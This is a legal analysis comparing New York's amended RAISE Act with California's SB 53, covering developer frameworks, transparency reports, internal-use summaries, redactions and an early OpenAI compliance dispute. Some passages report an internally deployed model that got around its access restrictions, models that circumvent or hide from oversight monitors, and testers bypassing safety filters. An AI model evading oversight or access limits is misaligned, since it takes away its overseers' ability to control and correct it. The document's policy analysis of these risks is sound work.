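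Bores also argued that the ban would change very little, because any company's board would be comfortable with a policy of not causing 100 deaths. If that is true of every company, the ban is unnecessary. His two claims are compatible if most developers would hold back a dangerous model voluntarily and the ban is meant to stop any that wouldn't.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

**The bill did not define "unreasonable."** Labenz asked how a developer could know that it had done enough. Bores replied that the law often relies on what a reasonable person would do, a short answer he admitted was "totally unsatisfying." He added that detailed rules for AI could be out of date within six months. He had received about as many requests for more specific wording as for less, and took this as a sign that the balance was about right.

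Bores was right that courts routinely use this standard, though equal numbers of complaints don't show that it is workable. Courts can apply it to drivers and doctors because they have many past cases and settled professional practices to draw on. Neither existed for the release of frontier models, so the first developer to be sued would have had little guidance.

The bill also set a size for critical harm but no probability. Labenz pointed out the difficulty with a rough example based on Covid. If a pandemic kills ten million people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one gives

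10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 expected deaths

This equals the bill's threshold for deaths. A developer that counted expected deaths might call the risk unreasonable, while one that asked whether a disaster was likely would not. The bill didn't specify which method to use, or whether a model's benefits could justify some risk.

Tests could not rule out a risk as small as 1 in 100,000. A developer would need to be 99.999% sure that its model was safe, and Labenz doubted that anyone could give such an assurance. A test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. Their results depend partly on the software they build around the model, and evaluators such as METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, warn that better software would probably let the same model do more. Bad results are therefore stronger evidence of danger than good results are of safety.

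Bores replied that companies would largely be acting on their own tests, and that a company had to do something if its tests showed that a model would cause deaths. This requirement addresses a company that ignores a bad result, but not one whose tests miss the danger.

The ban was also broader than his reply implied. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* describes it as covering a model that the developer "determines" would create an unreasonable risk, and AI Safety Newsletter ties it to what evaluations show. The bill contains neither condition. A developer whose tests showed no unreasonable risk could still have broken the law if the risk was in fact unreasonable, so companies could not have protected themselves by running easy tests. Careful testing would probably still have been a good defence, since whether a risk is unreasonable usually depends in part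 on what the developer should have known. Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025) overstates the ban by describing it as covering models with catastrophic risk, without saying that the risk had to be unreasonable.

Under the bill, a developer would decide for itself whether its model was safe enough to release, without needing a licence or approval from the state. The attorney general could sue afterwards if she disagreed. A developer could therefore be penalised for a decision it had made in good faith, and people worried about AI would have to rely on the judgement of the company with the most to gain from the release.

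Bores accepted the second description. He said companies would largely "grade their own homework", with an independent auditor and the reasonableness standard as checks. Zvi pointed to another limit on the companies' freedom, the attorney general's power to act before anyone had been hurt. But she would have had to learn of the problem first. The sponsors removed the auditor a few weeks after the interview, which would have left her to rely mainly on the published protocol, incident reports and whatever she could find out herself.

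Labenz suggested a compromise that would require the plan but drop the enforcement of what counts as reasonable. Bores turned it down, saying the bill was already a compromise. He had twice sent drafts to five or six major laboratories and had accepted most of the public criticisms of California's failed bill from the year before. He also worried that a company could submit a one-sentence plan. The Amended Act is close to what Labenz proposed, although it lists the subjects a plan must cover.

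**The ban would discourage open releases.** Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't monitor users or withdraw the model. Labenz thought a company like Meta might have to keep a powerful model private because nobody yet knew how to make an open version safe. Bores answered that the bill treated open and closed models alike and that developers should consider openness as one part of the risk. He said most people would agree that some capabilities, such as detailed help with bioweapons, should never be open to everyone. But he didn't want to shut down open development, and said legislators could change the law if it started to do so.

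Industry groups objected to the bill as a whole. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter signed by groups including the Chamber of Progress and TechFreedom, warned that the bill could cause New York to lose its leading position in technology.

### What happened to the audits and employee protections

The B print has no audit requirement and no protections for employees. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* wrongly lists third-party audits among the duties in the bill that had just passed.

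The mistake is easy to make because both clauses were in the March text and the A print, which the New York State Senate also published. The legislative tracker Open States dates the A print to 3 June and the B print to 9 June, so the sponsors dropped both clauses within those six days.

The audit clause would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting when the law took effect or ninety days after the company became a large developer, whichever was later. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and written a signed report on the company's steps to comply, any failures, and its internal controls. The company would have had to publish the report with redactions. The audit would have covered the whole section on developers' duties, including the test records and the deployment ban.

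Labenz doubted that auditors would be independent enough, because organizations that test models depend on the developers for access and are careful not to offend them. Bores shared the concern. He compared the audits to SOC 2, a private security audit that technology companies already demand of their suppliers, and said he would watch how the market developed.

In the same interview he had called both the audits and the employee protections "core" to the bill. Losing the audits weakened the testing duty more, because nobody outside the company would routinely check that it had run the tests it described. The A print required a protocol specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed it. The B print requires the protocol to "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the law. The mention of a third party looks like a leftover from the earlier design,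 since the law imposed no requirements on third parties.

Gounardes has since tried to bring back outside checks. On 15 May 2026, he introduced a Senate bill on third-party verification of compliance with the Amended Act (New York State Senate, 2026). An Assembly bill with the same title followed on 29 July (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### Which duties survived

The replacement text from the New York State Senate (2026) kept some of these duties in full and weakened or removed the rest.

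| Duty in the June 2025 bill | Amended Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety document and put it into practice | Same duty for the frontier AI framework, with an explicit duty to comply with it | Survived |
| Review the document every year | Same duty | Survived |
| Describe testing procedures in detail, covering six ways the risk could grow | Describe in detail how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, without the list of six | Softened |
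| Put appropriate safeguards in place | Describe and follow the developer's own approach to mitigation | Softened |
| Describe cybersecurity for all frontier models under the developer's control, including against sophisticated actors | Describe cybersecurity for unreleased model weights | Softened |
| Designate senior personnel responsible for compliance | Describe internal governance practices | Softened |
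| Send the document to two state authorities and show them a fuller version on request | No automatic duty, but the Office may require developers to send it their frameworks | Disappeared for now |
| Keep a record of tests that third parties could replicate | No equivalent, although large developers must publish summaries of their assessments and results | Disappeared |
| Do not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No equivalent | Disappeared |

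## The framework, the release report and the quarterly summary

The Amended Act requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk and to report what they find, but it does not list tests that a frontier model must pass. These developers must publish a frontier AI framework, add summaries of their findings to a transparency report whenever they release a model, and send the state confidential summaries about the models their own staff use.

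### The frontier AI framework

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must publish a framework prominently on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework replaces the safety and security protocol in the June 2025 bill. The developer decides most of the content, but whatever it writes becomes binding. If a company's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test each new model for four weeks, the company breaks the law by releasing a model after only three weeks of testing, even if the model is harmless.

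The developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects listed in paragraphs (a) to (j) of section 1421. The commitments in the right-hand column are invented examples of what a company might write.

| Required subject | Example of a commitment |
|---|---|
| (a) Building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework | We follow a named testing standard and explain any departure from it |
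| (b) Setting capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them | A model reaches our threshold if novices using it can plan a biological attack as well as trained biologists |
| (c) Applying mitigations based on the results | Above the threshold, filters block requests about producing viruses |
| (d) Reviewing assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively internally | A committee reviews both before release, and before more than 100 employees get access |
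| (e) Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | An outside laboratory tests the model and its filters for four weeks |
| (f) Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report | We publish a new report if further training raises any dangerous-capability score by a tenth |
| (g) Protecting unreleased model weights | No employee can copy the weights alone |
| (h) Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | A team on call investigates each alert within four hours |
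| (i) Internal governance to make sure all this happens | A named executive can stop a release |
| (j) Assessing and managing risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight | Software checks what every internal agent does and can cut off its access |

In its findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", but the ten subjects standardize only what the disclosures cover. If one company measured biological risk by how much its model helps students, and another by how well its model answers written questions, readers couldn't compare the results.

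A developer can break only the promises it has made, so it also has a reason to promise little. For example, a commitment to consider outside testing where appropriate would be almost impossible to break. The main protection against this is the Act's use of the words "in detail", but the Act doesn't define how much detail is enough. The news site Infobae reports that a research centre Governor Hochul has opened at Binghamton University will work with the Office to review companies' frameworks, so vague ones may at least be questioned.

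Paragraph (a) names no particular standard, so a developer can choose which ones to include in its framework. Paragraph (g) covers "unreleased model weights" (weights are a model's parameters). A company that offers a chatbot to the public but does not release the model's weights still has to describe how it protects them from both its own staff and outsiders.

### Capability thresholds and mitigations

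A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The Act allows several tiers. For biological weapons, the lower tier might be the ability to help someone with basic training make a known agent, and the higher tier might be the ability to help specialists design a new one.

The Act defines catastrophic risk in deaths, injuries and dollars, whereas tests measure what a model can do. It leaves the developer to judge which abilities could lead to more than fifty deaths. If the developer sets the threshold for safeguards too high, they may never come into use. Suppose a framework requires extra filters once a model helps novices complete 80% of the steps in a trial. A model that helps them complete 60% would need no extra filters, even if 60% is already dangerous.

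Paragraph (c) requires a developer to explain how the results of an assessment determine which safeguards it applies. These could include blocking certain requests, vetting customers or tightening security around the model's weights. The Act sets no minimum for how well the safeguards must work.

### The decision to release

Under paragraph (d), a developer must describe how it reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The Act doesn't define "extensively". Twenty researchers trying out a model for a week probably wouldn't count, while two thousand engineers using it every day to write code probably would. Each company will have to set a threshold between these cases, and a company that sets a high one could use a model internally for months before the review.

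The Act also doesn't prescribe what a developer must do if it reviews its mitigations and finds them inadequate. Under the Act, the developer can still release the model unless its own framework forbids it. Other laws, such as those on negligence, still apply.

### Third-party assessment

It is debatable whether paragraph (e) requires outside testing. The safer reading is that a large developer must explain its practice and follow it, even if it rarely uses outsiders. The developer must describe how it handles "using third parties", which seems to assume that it uses some. But the transparency report must state the *extent* to which outside evaluators took part, and that could be none. The sponsors also removed compulsory audits from the June 2025 bill before the legislature passed it, so it would be odd for paragraph (e) to imply a similar duty.

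The paragraph covers tests of mitigations as well as tests of models. For example, outsiders might spend a week trying to trick a model into giving forbidden help, to see whether the filters work. An audit, by contrast, would check whether the company had followed its framework.

### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". A company that publishes its first framework under the Act on 1 January 2027 must complete a review by the start of 2028, though it may decide that nothing needs to change.

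If the developer materially modifies its framework, it has thirty days to publish the new version with a justification. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the Act doesn't limit which reasons are acceptable. For example, a company could weaken a safeguard because a competitor had done so, provided it published that explanation.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of new biological and chemical weapons. From January, a similar change to a developer's frontier AI framework would almost certainly be material, because the thresholds determine when the safeguards apply.

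The thirty days could create a gap. Suppose a developer relaxes its framework on 1 March 2027, releases a model under the new rules on 10 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March. For three weeks, the public would compare the release with a framework the company had already replaced. But the developer would be taking a legal risk, since a court might hold it to the published version until the new one appeared, so publishing the change first would be safer.

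### The transparency report

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, or at the same time. The report must contain seven basic items:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it supports, such as text or images
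- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

None of these reveals whether the model is dangerous. A laboratory with $200 million in yearly revenue could find that its model gave expert-level help with nerve agents, release it, and satisfy this part of the Act with a single page that left out the finding.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more things:

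- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- any other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for that model

The summaries show how a developer applied the framework's general promises to a particular model. If the framework provides for outside testing and the report shows that no outsiders took part, a reader can ask why. But the Act requires summaries only of assessments carried out under the framework, so a developer can generally leave out other experiments.

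The report is due by the day of release. The company doesn't have to show it to anyone outside beforehand or get the state's approval.

### When a developer needs a new report

Companies adjust their models constantly, and the Act doesn't define "substantially modified". Paragraph (f) requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model qualifies, so each one determines when it has to publish a new report. A company that counted only new training runs would publish fewer reports than one that also counted new abilities, such as controlling a computer. Smaller developers have to make the same decision without having published a rule for it.

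Limited releases can also be hard to classify. A developer that gives twenty companies access to an unfinished model to look for faults probably hasn't deployed the model, because the main purpose is evaluation. If the same companies pay to use the model in their business, the developer has deployed it, and the report is due even though the public can't use the model yet.

### Why a system card can serve as the report

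Under section 1421, a developer complies if it publishes the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". This applies separately to the basic items and to the four summaries, so one system card can satisfy both requirements. The developer doesn't need to create a special New York form or repeat its findings under the Act's headings.

The card must still contain everything on the lists. A company could publish 200 pages of test results and still break the law by leaving out a way to contact it. The required information may also be hard to find, since the Act doesn't require an index or a separate summary for New York.

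### Risk from internal use

A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, so the report doesn't cover one that only the developer's own staff use. But a model has its abilities once it is trained, and employees may work with it for months before customers do. During that time, it often has fewer restrictions and has access to the company's own code and computers.

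OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model designed to work by itself for long periods. The model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not caught, including some that got around restrictions on its access. OpenAI paused the internal deployment, built new tests from the failures and improved its monitoring before restoring limited access. Each step the model took could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved, so the company also began to monitor sequences of actions.

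OpenAI did not describe these failures as catastrophic, and nothing in its account suggests that they came near the harms the Act covers. But they show that a model can cause trouble before release and that earlier testing can miss it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* warned that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Anthropic went further on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its August report argued that some forms of misalignment were more likely to cause catastrophic harm through internal use than through outside use.

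Paragraph (j) addresses this problem by requiring a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents the mechanisms people use to supervise it. A developer could include controls like those Anthropic described in the same report: automated checks of what models had done, isolated environments for training and testing, software that blocks certain actions, and reviews of proposed code changes. A useful framework would also explain how the developer tests these controls, because a monitor that detects every obvious violation might miss a model that hides what it is doing.

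### The quarterly summary

Section 1422 requires each large frontier developer to send the Office "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months. The developer can ask in writing for a different schedule, but the schedule must be reasonable and the Office has to agree.

The Act requires summaries of any assessments the developer has made, not a new assessment each quarter. A developer that made none in a quarter would apparently have nothing to summarize, although the Office might still want written confirmation of that. Some accounts describe this duty too broadly. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a local news report, refers to filing "quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks".

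How often a developer must assess the risk from using its models internally therefore depends on its framework. If the developer commits to assessing each new model before wide internal use and every six months after that, it must do so and send the Office a summary of each assessment. If it commits only to assessing risk when needed, the Office could receive very little.

According to National Law Review, current guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets the deadline at thirty days after the end of each calendar quarter. For 2027, this gives the following dates:

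| Quarter | Summary due by |
|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | 30 April 2027 |
| April to June 2027 | 30 July 2027 |
| July to September 2027 | 30 October 2027 |
| October to December 2027 | 30 January 2028 |

The first summary will presumably cover January to March, because the duty starts on 1 January. National Law Review advises developers to confirm which period applies to them.

With quarterly summaries, the Office may not learn about an assessment until months after it ends. If a developer finished one on 2 January 2027, its summary could arrive on 30 April, 118 days later. OpenAI restored access to its long-running model several weeks before publishing its account, and a regulator relying on quarterly summaries could easily learn of a similar episode after it was over. The Act requires faster reporting only for critical safety incidents, and many worrying results would not qualify.

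Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that large developers consider asking for a schedule with fewer summaries. That would reduce their paperwork but lengthen the delay. The Office could instead agree to a summary shortly before or after each new model goes into extensive internal use. This might suit both sides better than fixed dates, since the risk changes most when a company starts using a more capable model.

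### Who can read the summaries

The Office must provide a confidential way to submit the summaries and must restrict access to authorized staff. It may pass them to other government bodies, and it must consider whether to send them to the attorney general.

The Act also exempts the quarterly summaries from New York's freedom of information law, but the exemption cites the wrong section. It refers to reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", while the duty to send them is in section 1422. Someone who wanted a summary could argue that the exemption doesn't cover it. A court would probably reject that argument, since the legislature's intention is clear and no report under section 1421 fits the description.

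There are good reasons to keep the summaries confidential, since publishing one could expose a weakness in a company's monitoring or reveal an unannounced model to competitors. But confidentiality also prevents outside researchers from checking whether a summary makes sense, and the public will learn about internal risk mainly from what companies choose to publish. Anthropic's August report, for example, covers both internal use and unreleased models.

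### Redactions

A developer may remove information from the documents it publishes under section 1421 if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. For example, a company could remove the steps of a test on nerve agents and note that it left out technical details to protect public safety.

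In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, written before Hochul signed the amendment, a practitioner predicted that developers would redact their frameworks more heavily than their transparency reports, because frameworks deal more with risk assessment and cybersecurity. Developers do seem likely to redact how they protect model weights, since a detailed public description could help a thief. Redacting a capability threshold would be harder to justify, because a developer can usually state the threshold without explaining how to build a weapon.

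The developer has to keep the unredacted information for five years. The Act doesn't specify when the five years begin, but the natural starting point is publication. On that reading, a company that published a redacted report on 1 June 2027 would have to keep the redacted passages until 1 June 2032. The Act has no procedure for the Office to request them, although the attorney general could presumably obtain them in a lawsuit.

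The retention rule covers only what a developer has redacted. If a developer never included a test result in its report, the rule does not require it to keep that result.

The Act lets a developer redact only the documents it publishes, not the summary it sends to the Office, though any summary leaves out some detail.

### False and misleading statements

The RAISE Act bans materially false or misleading statements by any frontier developer about how much catastrophic risk its models pose and what it does to manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks.

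The ban extends beyond the documents the Act requires and could apply to a blog post, an interview or a confidential summary. It also covers statements that are true but misleading. For example, a company might run six tests for biological danger, find that its model does alarmingly well on one, and announce only that five tests found no cause for concern.

The law makes an exception for a developer's statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". If a company tests a model carefully and reports that the model can't plan a cyberattack, the company is protected even if someone later gets the model to plan one. If it sincerely reported the same thing after one afternoon of testing, it would have acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably.

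A smaller developer can violate this ban only by making a statement, so the easiest way for it to comply may be to say nothing. Large developers don't have that option because they must publish summaries of their results. For them, the ban is an important check on what they choose to include.

### An example: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, more than three months before New York's duties begin. Infobae names Anthropic among the large developers that will have to register, so the company would need all four summaries for a similar release in 2027. The card's executive summary already includes each one in some form.

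| Required summary | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Evaluations of chemical and biological weapons, ability to do AI research, misalignment and cyberattacks |
| Results | CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2; far from able to replace Anthropic's researchers; low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment; no sign that it can develop new offensive cyber capabilities |
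| Involvement of third parties | External tests supported the finding on AI research |
| Other steps under the framework | The same expanded biological safeguards as on two earlier models |

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, are a good example of the tiers that paragraph (b) allows. CB-1 concerns the production of known weapons, and CB-2 the production of new ones. Anthropic decided to treat Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, so it released the model with the expanded safeguards. Paragraph (c) calls for developers to explain this kind of link between results and mitigations.

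Anthropic ruled out CB-2 mostly by comparing Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 performed much like that model and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in it. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limited the new model's ability to replace scarce human experts. Readers who want more detail on the comparison would have to consult a separate document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That card covers two versions of one model with different levels of safeguards, so it also shows how a single document could serve as the report for more than one version.

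For misalignment, Anthropic gave its conclusion and referred readers to the August risk report for the reasoning. This probably satisfies the Act, which requires only a summary. The summary itself has to be in the transparency report, so a link without the conclusion probably wouldn't be enough.

The statement on third parties is the least detailed of the four. Anthropic's release announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. The Act requires disclosure only of the extent of their involvement, not their names. A sentence on which risks they tested for, how long they had and what access they were given would be more informative than the names.

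The Act would let Anthropic omit much of the card. The results on bias, child safety, mental health, election integrity and political even-handedness all fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic could also leave out how often the model refuses harmless requests, as well as its own evaluation of covert influence campaigns, which are not among the ways of causing catastrophe that the Act lists.

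A developer could also leave out some cybersecurity results. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An attack that a person directed throughout would probably fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic still published the result, but another developer with a similar one could omit it from its report, as long as the omission did not make its statements about catastrophic risk misleading.

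## What an assessment must show in New York and in California

A developer can use a system card written for California's SB 53 almost unchanged in New York, because both laws require the same four summaries from large developers. In either state, an assessment has to show whether a model has reached thresholds the developer chose. The laws differ mainly in how fully the developer must explain its methods and in how much control the state has over the information it gets.

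### Where the two texts differ

California's rules begin at section 22757.10 of its Business and Professions Code. New York copied section 22757.12, the part on frameworks and transparency reports, into its own section 1421 with a few changes. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces that part. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, has the full act, including its employee protections. The table lists the differences that affect assessments.

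| Subject | California (SB 53) | New York (Amended Act) |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the same ten |
| Schedule for summaries of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer requests and the Office accepts |
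| Sharing those summaries within government | No express power | The Office may share them and must consider sending them to the attorney general |
| Staff who may read them | Those with a "specific need to know" | Those "authorized to know" |
| Voluntary disclosure | The law encourages reports that match or exceed industry best practice | No equivalent |
| Power to add disclosure duties by regulation | None | The Office may consider further reporting or publication requirements |
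| Protection for employees who report a breach | Yes | None in the Act |
| Instruction to courts | Read the law liberally to achieve its purposes | None |

The June 2025 bill also used the phrase "in detail", but only for the description of a developer's testing procedure. The Amended Act extends it to every subject a framework must cover, including cybersecurity and internal governance.

The rule on schedules gives New York a small advantage over California. In California, a developer can switch to sending summaries every six months by writing to the Office of Emergency Services, as long as the schedule is reasonable. In New York, it has to keep sending them every three months until New York's Office agrees to a different schedule. If that Office refuses, the developer will be writing quarterly summaries anyway and would save little by sending California fewer.

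The faulty cross-reference in New York's confidentiality rule seems to be left over from California's law. California put the duty to send summaries in the same section as the framework, and its public-records exemption correctly cites that section. New York moved the duty to its section on reporting but apparently forgot to update the exemption.

### What neither law requires

A developer can satisfy both laws without running any particular test, as long as it follows the method in its framework. It must address dangerous capabilities, but it decides how often and how thoroughly to look for them.

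Neither law sets a pass mark, and both leave outside evaluation optional, whereas Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027.

Neither state requires anyone to conclude that a model is safe enough to release. Lima-Strong (2025) explains in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that California's vetoed SB 1047, as its sponsor first wrote it, would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. New York's June 2025 bill did not require a written finding of this kind, but to comply with its deployment ban, a developer would have had to judge whether the risk was unreasonable.

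Some companies complained about the lack of a clear standard even before the bill was amended. According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the AI Alliance Association, whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, told New York's legislative leaders that the safety and security protocol would add "layers of busy work" without clear standards for satisfactory procedures. The complaint was partly justified, because the bill specified no tests. It applies even more to the Amended Act, which also dropped the requirement that the remaining risk be reasonable. But the Amended Act lets companies write the standard themselves, so an unclear standard is less of a worry for them.

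### A dangerous model and a candid developer

Suppose that a large developer sets a biological threshold in its framework: a model reaches it if novices using the model can plan the production of a known virus as well as trained biologists can. The company's new model passes the threshold. Testers then try to get past the filters that should block such requests, and succeed in 30 of 100 attempts. If each attempt is independent, a user who tries five times will get through with probability

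1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

The company judges its safeguards weak, publishes all of this in its system card, and releases the model the same day. Its framework says a committee will review the results before any release. The committee has done so, and the framework doesn't limit what the committee may decide.

In a variation that changes one fact, the company commits in its framework not to release a model above the threshold unless its filters stop at least 95 of 100 attempts. The company releases the model anyway.

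| Text | The framework leaves the decision open | The framework forbids the release |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 bill | Probably unlawful | Unlawful |
| SB 53 | Lawful | Unlawful, with a fine of up to $1 million |
| Amended Act | Lawful | Unlawful, with a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

Under the June 2025 bill, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), the attorney general could have sought a fine and asked a court to stop a release even if the company's own document left the release decision open. The grounds would have been the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place and the deployment ban.

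She would still have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. Crossing a threshold doesn't prove that, since a cautious company might set its threshold low. The published test results would have helped her more. A company that admits its filters fail 30% of the time has partly conceded that better safeguards could have prevented or mitigated an attack. The bill made that one of the conditions for holding a developer responsible for what a terrorist did.

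This would have given companies a reason to publish less, although the bill also prohibited knowing, materially misleading omissions from the documents it required.

Under SB 53 and the Amended Act, the candid company has done everything the law requires by publishing a framework, following it and summarizing the results honestly. It probably has no incident to report, because no one has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived its developer. The state could learn about the danger from the system card at the same time as the public. Other laws, such as those on negligence or public nuisance, might still apply.

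If a company releases a model when its own framework forbids it, the company breaks both states' laws, even if it is open about doing so. The good-faith exception covers only what a company says, not its failure to follow its framework.

But the company could make the same release lawful by rewriting its framework first. It could delete the 95% rule, publish the new version with any justification it liked, and release the model the next day. The main deterrent would be the publicity, which may matter to a company with cautious customers or investors, but may matter less to one that has already published its own failing test results.

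### The argument that New York demands more

The sponsors presented the words "in detail" and "handle" as a gain over California. The case for that view can be set out in steps:

1. California requires a company to describe how it approaches each subject, while New York requires a detailed description of how it handles each one.
2. A company can describe an approach by stating its aims. To describe in detail how it handles something, it has to set out a procedure, including who does what and what follows from the result.
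3. Outsiders can compare a procedure with what the company actually did. They can't do this with an aim.
4. A company that departs from its published framework can be fined.
5. New York's wording therefore makes a company answerable for more of its conduct.

For example, a company might write that it "evaluates biological risk using methods suited to the model". Almost any test would be consistent with this description of its approach. If the company instead writes that forty novices will each spend eight hours on a planning task before every release, it breaks the law if it uses only ten.

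The drafting history supports the argument. New York's legislators started from a near copy of SB 53 and bargained to change these words, and courts usually assume such a change has a purpose.

The step about aims is the weakest, because the word "approach" can mean a method as well as an attitude. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", which is hard to do without stating the thresholds. California's courts must also read the law liberally, so a judge there could demand nearly as much detail as one in New York.

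#### California punishes the same breach

Under SB 53, a large developer can also be fined for failing to comply with its own framework. Any argument that New York's law is stricter therefore has to depend on how much a company must promise, rather than on whether its promises are enforceable.

The two states may not differ much in practice, because a company can publish one framework for both. If it adds the forty-novice trial to that framework to satisfy New York and then runs the trial with ten novices, California can fine it too, since SB 53 applies to whatever the framework contains. New York's wording would then have raised the standard in both states. But the new wording will change little if the frameworks companies wrote for California are already detailed enough.

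#### Enforceable promises reward vague ones

A company can break only the promises it has made, so a careful lawyer would advise it to promise "appropriate human trials" rather than a trial with forty novices. Enforcement could therefore make safety frameworks less informative than they were when voluntary, which is a serious objection to both laws.

New York's law deals with vague frameworks better than California's SB 53 does. Under the New York State Legislature's text, the attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a "compliant" document. A framework that isn't detailed therefore violates the Act even if the company has broken no promise in it. SB 53 also penalizes documents that don't comply, but its requirements are easier to meet with general statements.

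This answer depends on someone deciding what "in detail" means, which the Office could do by regulation. It might require each framework to state, for every threshold, the test used, the number of participants and the score that counts as crossing it. California's Office of Emergency Services has no similar power under SB 53, which lets it make regulations only to recognize federal rules on incident reporting.

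A regulation could base such a rule solely on the words "in detail", which the sponsors accepted for all ten subjects. A developer might reply that the sponsors rejected such a rule in June 2025, when they removed the clause on third-party checks from the A print published by the New York State Senate. But the sponsors agreed to "in detail" after that removal.

The Act refers to additional *reporting or publication* requirements, so the Office could probably make a company publish its pass mark, but it probably could not set that mark. Even with the mark published, the candid company in the thought experiment could still release the dangerous model if its framework left the decision open.

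#### Who checks the promises

A detailed promise is useful only if someone can check whether the company kept it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the policy group ARI, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement there will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

Outsiders may learn from New York's wording what to look for, but it doesn't give them access to the company's tests. Readers of a system card usually can't tell how many participants a trial had unless the company discloses the number.

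California gives employees more protection than New York does if they report violations. SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law, they can report it to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the employer may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The Amended Act has no such provisions, so an employee in New York would have to rely on general labour law.

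On paper, New York requires somewhat more of a company's safety framework, while California better protects the people who know whether the company has followed it. A company with staff in both states could face pressure from both laws.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

These problems arose in an early dispute under SB 53. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework, as Beatrice Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

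The framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding capabilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, as it had explained in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in that model.

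Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests while it developed better ones.

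Nolan reported that California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the dispute did not settle what SB 53 requires. But OpenAI's framework was specific enough for outsiders to allege a particular breach within days, even though California requires only a description of the company's approach. This counts against the strongest version of the argument for New York's law.

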